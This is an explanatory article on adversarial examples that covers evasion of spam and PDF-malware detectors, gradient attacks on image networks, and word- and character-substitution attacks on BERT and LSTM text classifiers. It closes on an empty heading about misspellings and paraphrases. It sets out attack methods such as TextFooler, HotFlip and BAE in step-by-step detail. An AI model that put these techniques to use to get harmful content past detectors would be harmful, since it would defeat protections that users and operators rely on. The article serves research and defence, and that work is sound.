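# Adversarial examples against text and graph classifiers, and whether adversarial training and ensembles make detectors robust

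## What is an adversarial example, and when is a detector robust?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might label an email as "spam" or "legitimate", a file as "malware" or "harmless", or an account in a payment network as "fraudulent" or "honest". Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples.

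An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace adversarial examples against simple spam filters to two papers from 2004. Their work is a taxonomy of attacks and defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published to give the field a standard vocabulary. NIST (2026) released a draft successor centred on AI agents on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final one.

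### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most two-way classifiers compute a numerical score before they give a label. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), an input with a score below zero counts as legitimate and anything else as malicious. This cut-off is called the threshold, and whoever runs the classifier can move it.

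A false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it flags. A false negative is a malicious input that the classifier misses, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious inputs it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate.

A detector is a classifier that separates unwanted inputs from legitimate ones. Its threshold is usually set to hold the false-positive rate at a fixed low level, because even a small rate produces many errors at high volume. For example, a mail service that handles ten million legitimate messages a day would block ten thousand of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Operators therefore tend to decide first how many false positives they can tolerate, and accept the false negatives that result. Spammers try to increase the number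 of false negatives.

### Four harmless words

The simplest spam filter is linear. It gives every word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail, and adds up the weights of the words in the message:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and an advertisement scores +3. The spammer adds four harmless words below the advertisement, each with a weight of −0.8. The new score is 3 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the message passes. The altered message is an adversarial example because the advertisement and its link are still there and any reader would still call it spam. If the spammer had deleted the advertisement instead, the message would also have passed, but its true label would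 have changed, so passing it would not have been a mistake.

A spammer who knows the filter's weights can easily choose the words. The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature of the input changes. For a linear filter, this is the list of weights, so the spammer sorts it and starts with the most negative. A neural network's gradient differs from one input to the next, so an attacker has to recompute it as the input changes, but still uses it to lower the score.

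A score of −0.2 is only just low enough to pass the filter, and Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can easily catch such a message by shifting the threshold a little. A threshold of −0.5 would catch it, but would also block legitimate mail that scores between −0.5 and 0. The spammer can respond with a fifth word, which lowers the score to −1.0. Biggio and colleagues therefore model an attacker who pushes the score as low as the rules allow, not just past the boundary.

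### The threat model

The spammer in the example carries out an evasion attack, changing only the input to a filter that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by planting emails in the training set so that the filter learns the wrong weights. The two attacks need different defences, and robustness to evasion is not evidence of robustness to poisoning.

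Any claim that a detector withstands evasion needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because no experiment could contradict the claim without one.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. This distinction mostly disappears for a detector, because there are only two labels and the attacker wants malicious inputs to receive the legitimate one. Carlini and colleagues note that a defender may not care about an attack that gets a harmless program labelled as malware.

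Researchers usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An altered input x′ is allowed if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance from the original x and ε is the budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest counting the words that the attacker manipulates, and for a graph one can count the edges that the attacker adds or removes. Researchers use the budget in place of requiring that the true label stay the same, assuming that a small change cannot turn spam into something else.

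That assumption fits some attackers badly. A spammer has to keep the sales pitch and a virus writer has to keep the harmful behaviour, but neither needs to stay close to an earlier message or file. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of spam sent as a picture, which the spammer composes from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Sometimes attackers are more constrained than a budget would suggest. According to Biggio and colleagues, removing content from PDF malware is not feasible, so the attacker can only add it. Carlini and colleagues accept that small budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. However, a filter that withstands four added words may still pass a message that the spammer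 has completely rewritten.

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the attacker also knows the training data and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can often send it inputs and observe the outputs. Finding an adversarial example takes longer when the system returns only a label rather than a score, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

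An attacker can also build a copy of the detector. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who knows what kind of spam filter is in use but has seen neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker collects spam and legitimate emails from elsewhere, trains a substitute filter on them and creates adversarial examples against the substitute. Examples that also get past the real filter are said to transfer. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used such a copy to evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

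### Static and adaptive attacks

Suppose the defender notices the four harmless words and sets their weights to zero. The old message now scores +3 again and the filter blocks it. If the defender tested the filter only by replaying old messages, the repair would look like a complete success. Such a test is a static attack, meaning one that ignores the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defender has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. An adaptive spammer would look at the new weights, find other words with weights of −0.7 and add five of them, one more than before, for a score of −0.5.

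Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to attackers who are unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, and as no evidence that the defence will withstand later attacks. They ask evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The list of four neutralised words would not qualify, because a spammer could recover it with a few test messages.

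### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy puts a number on all this. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for image classifiers, define it as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. For n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and a set Δ(xᵢ) of permitted versions of each, that is

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of inputs i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in Δ(xᵢ))

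where f(x′) is the label that the classifier gives to x′. One successful alteration is enough to lose the input.

Suppose a linear filter scores five spam messages at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The spammer may only add words. The lowest weight of any word is −0.8, and many words have that weight.

| Words the spammer may add | Messages the filter still blocks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
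| 1 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The filter is the same in every row, so "60% robust" is meaningful only with the allowed change stated, as in "60% robust against two added words". The kind of change matters as much as the number of changes. Suppose a single word contributes two of the points in the message that scores 3. If the threat model also lets the spammer misspell words, misspelling that word and adding two others brings the score to 3 − 2 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the message passes. Adding three words, at 0.8 points each, would only lower the score to +0.6, and the filter would still catch the message.

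A detector's robust accuracy should be measured on malicious inputs and reported with its false-positive rate, because a filter that blocked all mail would score 100% at any attack budget.

### Why a failed attack proves little

The figures in the table are exact because the best attack on a linear filter is obvious. Researchers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly for neural networks. Croce and colleagues note that under common distance limits the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Instead, researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

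A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that input, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A badly chosen step size or too few iterations will raise the measured figure without making the classifier more robust.

Gradient masking can also make a detector look more robust than it is. The defence makes the gradient useless to the attack, but the adversarial examples remain. For example, if a filter rounds its score to a whole number, almost any tiny change to the input leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then zero nearly everywhere, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow, yet the four harmless words still fool the filter. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing the attack with one that uses no gradients. The gradient-free attack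 should normally do worse, so if it does better, masking is the likely cause. They also suggest checking that the attack's success rate climbs to 100% as the budget grows without limit. If it does not, the attack itself is probably faulty.

Adding attacks to a test can lower the upper bound on a detector's robust accuracy but never raise it, as long as the tester counts an input as a failure when any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack gets messages 1 to 30 out of 100 past a filter, and another gets messages 21 to 50 past it, robust accuracy would be 70% measured with either attack alone, but it is at most 50% when both are counted. Croce and colleagues built their benchmark around AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each runs only on the inputs where the earlier ones failed. In March 2021 the top model on one of their image leaderboards labelled 92.23% of unaltered pictures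 correctly, and 66.58% under AutoAttack. A slightly broader set of attacks lowered the second figure to 66.56%.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction on a given input. The share of inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack gets 30 of 100 spam messages through and a certificate covers 45 others, robust accuracy lies between 45% and 70%, because the remaining 25 messages are undecided. According to Croce and colleagues, the lower bound is often far too low, especially when the training did not prepare the model for certification. Carlini and colleagues stress that such proofs carry no guarantee for inputs that were not certified, which for a spam filter include all future mail.

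### Average accuracy and the worst case

Developers normally measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This accuracy is an average over inputs chosen without regard to the classifier, but an attacker picks inputs to make it fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

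Suppose the spam filter's vocabulary has 50,000 words, of which twenty have a weight of −0.8 and the rest have no negative weight. Adding four different words at random to the message that scores +3 would get it past the filter only if all four came from those twenty, and the odds of that are roughly one in 50 trillion. Random testing would almost certainly miss this weakness, but a spammer who had the list of weights could find it by sorting the list.

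High average accuracy on ordinary mail also doesn't show which of two filters is harder to fool. A second filter might give the same verdict as the first on every message in the test set, and the same score of +3 to the advertisement, but spread its evidence over many more words, so that no harmless word lowers the score by more than 0.1. The spammer would then need to add thirty words instead of four.

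## What did the 2013 papers find, and why do adversarial examples exist?

Spammers were padding their messages with harmless words years before anyone fooled a neural network with an altered image. Much of the later research builds on two papers from 2013. In one, Biggio and colleagues attacked malware detectors to study evasion, and in the other, Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues studied image classifiers. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue that neural network researchers rediscovered much of what spam researchers had known since 2004. Biggio has a stake in that claim, but the early spam papers support it.

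### Good words against spam filters

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their naive Bayes filter was linear because it added up a weight for each word, equal to the logarithm of how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost one point per added word, which allowed up to 20 added words. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when they were unaltered and all 481 after the spammer added words.

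Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this. For each incoming message, it estimates how likely a spammer is to have produced it by disguising some other message. It missed only 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. However, the simulated spammer was still targeting the old filter, so the attack was static. When the researchers let both sides keep responding, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that spammers overused lost their value, so spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

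In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that a real spammer does not know the filter's weights. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one with naive Bayes and one with maximum entropy (also known as logistic regression). Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling errors. They then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

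| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed, maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word counts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Query the filter for any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Query the filter for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses were words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. An attacker who can query the filter edits a legitimate message towards a spam message, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The resulting message scores just above the threshold, so the attacker can add single dictionary words to it and see which ones get the message through. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but an attacker who could query it needed fewer words to get spam past it, because some of its weights were much more negative.

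The best-word attack reduced the amount of spam that the maximum-entropy filter blocked by 99.94%. After retraining on altered messages, the filter blocked about as much as before the attack, but the messages for retraining and for testing drew on the same list of good words. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, also asked how close an attacker can get to the smallest possible change using queries alone. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and moves it towards the spam message the attacker wants to send. At each step it undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still passes the result. They proved that when no such step remains, an attacker facing a linear filter over words has made at most twice the minimum number of changes.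 In their tests, the attacker never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum.

### Following the gradient: Biggio and colleagues

All of these filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, found that only 0.025% of their malicious files could evade it, and attributed this to its nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli think the attack was too crude for a nonlinear classifier, and that a better attack would have followed the gradient.

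Biggio and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original malicious input, g is the detector's score, d measures distance and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attack solves it by gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x and scale it to length one.
2. Move x a fixed distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the score.
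3. If x is now further than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the score hardly falls any more.

This can go wrong where there are no training examples. Nothing in training fixes the score in such a region, so the descent may stall there while the detector still flags the input. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they call mimicry:

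F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the term's weight. Minimising F lowers the score and moves x towards legitimate examples.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. Because keywords can only be added whole, the attack picked the permitted change that best matched the gradient. The researchers fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5% and measured how many malicious files each detector missed.

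One detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The attack almost always evaded it with 5 to 10 additions. Usually it raised the count of only one keyword, /Linearized, which is found mainly in legitimate files. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files that the real detector had labelled. These results come from changing keyword counts, but Biggio and colleagues argue that turning the counts back into a PDF is straightforward.

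The neural network looked much safer because its score was so flat around most malicious files that the descent stopped after a few steps. The network's final step squeezes the score, g, into the range from 0 to 1, which multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g). That factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at 0.9999. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow, and the network then missed far more files. The flat score had masked the gradient, an effect called gradient masking, although nobody had intended it as a defence. Against the linear SVM, mimicry made the attack less successful because it led the attacker along a less direct path.

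### The smallest change: Szegedy and colleagues

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were not thinking about attackers. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to the object or its background. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

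minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of r. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a sum instead:

c × ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is high when the network gives label l a low probability. A large c keeps the change small but may leave the label as it was. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that a search over c finds the value that gives the closest adversarial example.

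The changes were almost invisible. On 64 photographs given to AlexNet, a well-known image network, the average change per pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. In the paper's examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

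They also tested whether the examples transfer. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C have the same design, while B has more units. The table shows the errors each network made on altered test images. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered ones.

| Images altered for | Average change per pixel | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
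|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.06 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest successful changes transferred poorly, probably because they barely cross one network's boundary and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to 0.1, between 22% and 98% of the images fooled the other networks. Biggio and Roli accept minimal changes as a measure of a network's sensitivity, but not as a model of a real attacker.

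Szegedy and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of ordinary images and a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error on MNIST fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These errors were measured on unaltered images, so they show that the training improved ordinary accuracy but don't measure robust accuracy.

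### Rare pockets or simple addition?

Networks that did well on new images still failed on near-copies of them, which was puzzling. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near almost every image. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. The product of these limits is roughly 790,000, which would allow a small change to grow very large. But they point out that a high limit does not prove that such a change exists.

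Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Take a linear score w·x, where w lists the weights of n features, and let an attacker change every feature by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each feature up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

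ε × m × n

Suppose ε is 0.01 and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. With 100 features, the attacker can raise the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1. With 10,000 features, the attacker can raise it by 10 without changing any feature by more than before. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of features. For 10,000 features it is about 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so harmless.

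Goodfellow and colleagues argue that popular neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because they are designed to be easy to train. On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and any large enough step in roughly the right direction produces one. Adversarial examples would also transfer between networks, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and tend to be fooled by the same directions.

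They tested this by giving a linear classifier digits altered to fool a neural network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near a learned centre, matched the neural network's wrong digit in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. RBF networks were also far less confident when fooled, but they are poor at recognising ordinary variations of an image.

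Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their linearity argument does not explain all the mistakes or all the transfer. Having many features is also not enough to make a linear classifier fail. It fails only if ε × m × n exceeds the distance between the original score and the threshold, and that distance can grow with n too. If the original image in the example scored 500, a drop of 10 would not change its classification. Linearity also does not explain why training produces weights that leave so little room for error. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

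### From one step to many: FGSM and PGD

The linear argument leads directly to a fast attack. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on an input x with true label y. For a small change η, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker wants the last term to be as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. Each pixel contributes its own change multiplied by its own entry in the gradient, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the entry's sign:

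x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the method of Szegedy and colleagues solves an optimisation problem for each one. For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of one such classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε lets each pixel change by a quarter of its range, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost purely black and white.

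When a network bends, the gradient at the starting point soon stops being a good guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the image to the permitted region. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projecting means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. If a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01, three upward steps take it to 0.53, and a fourth leaves it there. The pixel can move back down if the sign of its gradient changes. PGD raises the loss, whereas the attack by Biggio and colleagues lowers the detector's score, but both alternate a gradient step with a projection. Biggio and Roli list projected-gradient attacks among the rediscoveries.

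### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, and write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted change δ:

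E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps a classifier with ordinary inputs, but an attacker can use it to fool the classifier. The /Linearized keyword is a good example because it is a sign of a legitimate PDF, but anyone can add it.

A simplified version of a model they analyse shows why training favours such features. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages only +0.03 and −0.03, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it separates the classes much better. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 300, and is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 cuts its accuracy to about 0.5%. A classifier that uses only A starts at 84% and drops to 83%.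 Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it would produce the more fragile classifier.

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog to any person. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly when the new training labels had been chosen at random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. The network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for real photographs.

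Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations might also shift the visible features slightly towards the new label, and found that this effect accounts for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment is less open to this objection. It gave every class one fixed new label, so all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that relied on the visible features would learn the wrong label for each class and do worse than guessing, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

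The same paper gives evidence that network design is not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an already robust network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, even with a different network design. Training on pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network produced almost no robustness. Linearity may explain how many small changes add up to a large one, but the data affect which directions a network becomes sensitive to.

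Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so they appear to be errors of one model. Ilyas and colleagues accept these counterexamples and claim only that fragile features are one cause, possibly among others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether those features are useful at all. Ilyas and colleagues had found and tested them only with supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Even if fragile features are only one cause, they are enough to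 keep a classifier vulnerable unless its training discourages it from using them. Adversarial training tries to do this by fitting the model to the worst permitted version of each input.

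## How are text classifiers attacked?

FGSM and PGD fool image classifiers by changing every pixel slightly, but words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it almost always produces an embedding that doesn't correspond to any word.

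Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that readers can see every changed word, whereas people don't notice a faint change to a whole image. Changing a single word can also change the true label. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, a classifier that switches from positive to negative is right, so the new review is not an adversarial example. Limiting the attacker to one word therefore doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same, so attacks on text also need rules about which words can replace which.

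### One sentence through a word-substitution attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, divides every attack into four parts: a goal, constraints, a way of proposing candidate changes, and a search method. The review "This film offers many delights and surprises" shows how these parts fit together. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) used this review to compare attacks on BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text. Developers often train BERT further on labelled examples to make a classifier.

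In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed TextFooler, one of the attacks in that comparison, for an attacker who sees the classifier's scores but not its parameters. The attacker tries to change the classifier's answer from positive to negative.

TextFooler collects up to 50 candidate replacements for each word it targets, choosing those with the most similar embeddings. For "film", the candidates might include "movie" and "flick". Ordinary embeddings often place opposites like "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar sentences, so the attack uses embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

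The constraints then remove unsuitable candidates. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and their embeddings must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). A second network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the original and modified sentences into embeddings, which must also be similar enough. The attack does not replace common words like "the".

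Even this short review has far too many versions to try. With 50 candidates for each of five words, there are 51⁵, or about 345 million, combinations. TextFooler therefore starts by ranking the words, deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of w = F(sentence) − F(sentence without w)

Suppose the review has a positive score of 0.98, which falls to 0.70 without "delights" and to 0.95 without "film". The attack starts with "delights", whose importance is 0.28, and tries its candidate replacements. If any of them flips the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

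In Garg and Ramakrishnan's test, TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which BERT labelled negative. The attack had replaced four of the seven words, and the result is barely English. "Citations" may have passed the part-of-speech check because the word it replaced, "offers", can be a noun as well as a verb.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters can avoid most of this trial and error. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose between real characters instead of moving to points between them. Their classifier reads each character as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet: 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 for all the others. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the loss J changes by approximately

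∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for a and b at that position. One run of the network and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every possible swap in the text. Trying each swap separately in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70 symbols, would take 13,800 runs.

The estimate can be wrong because a swap is a large step, so HotFlip, like PGD, recomputes the gradient after each swap. It also tracks the ten most promising sequences of swaps rather than just one.

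Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news into four topics. By changing at most 10% of an article's characters, HotFlip made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. When the wrong answer needed only 50% confidence, HotFlip changed an average of 4.2% of the characters. In a report about the centenary of the township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology.

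The method can also swap whole words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues limited it to close synonyms with the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Genetic search and BERT as a thesaurus

Alzantot and colleagues reported a much higher success rate with an attack that uses only scores. Their genetic algorithm starts with 60 altered copies of a review, each with one replaced word. It then repeats the following steps for up to 20 generations:

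1. Score every copy with the classifier, and stop if one of them gets the wrong label.
2. Keep the best copy, and choose pairs of parents from the whole population, including that copy, favouring those closest to the wrong label.
3. Build each new copy by taking every word at random from one of its two parents.
4. Replace one more word in each new copy with a near-synonym that fits the surrounding words.

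The attack targeted an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. It succeeded on 97% of reviews from IMDB, a film website, and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. A simpler attack that made one replacement after another succeeded on 52%.

BERT made it easier to find replacements that fit the context. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, hides a word and replaces it with BERT's prediction, or inserts a predicted word next to it. A word that fits the context can still reverse the meaning. For example, BERT might well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". BAE relies on the sentence encoder to filter out such candidates. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the original word visible while BERT generates alternatives, which keeps them closer to the original. It also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

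BERT gave the label "negative" to all of these versions of the film review:

| Attack | Altered review |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | This flick citations disparate revel and surprises |
| BAE, replacing words | This movie offers enough delights and surprises |
| BAE, inserting words | This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises |
| BAE, replacing and inserting | This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises |

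The last version is, if anything, more favourable than the original. It cannot have fooled BERT by becoming a negative review.

Li and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT classifiers. Before the attacks, the classifiers correctly labelled 90.9% of film reviews and 94.2% of news articles.

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
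| IMDB reviews | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB reviews | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| News topics | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| News topics | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| News topics | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

TextFooler relies heavily on its ranking step. The full attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

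### Misspellings and paraphrases

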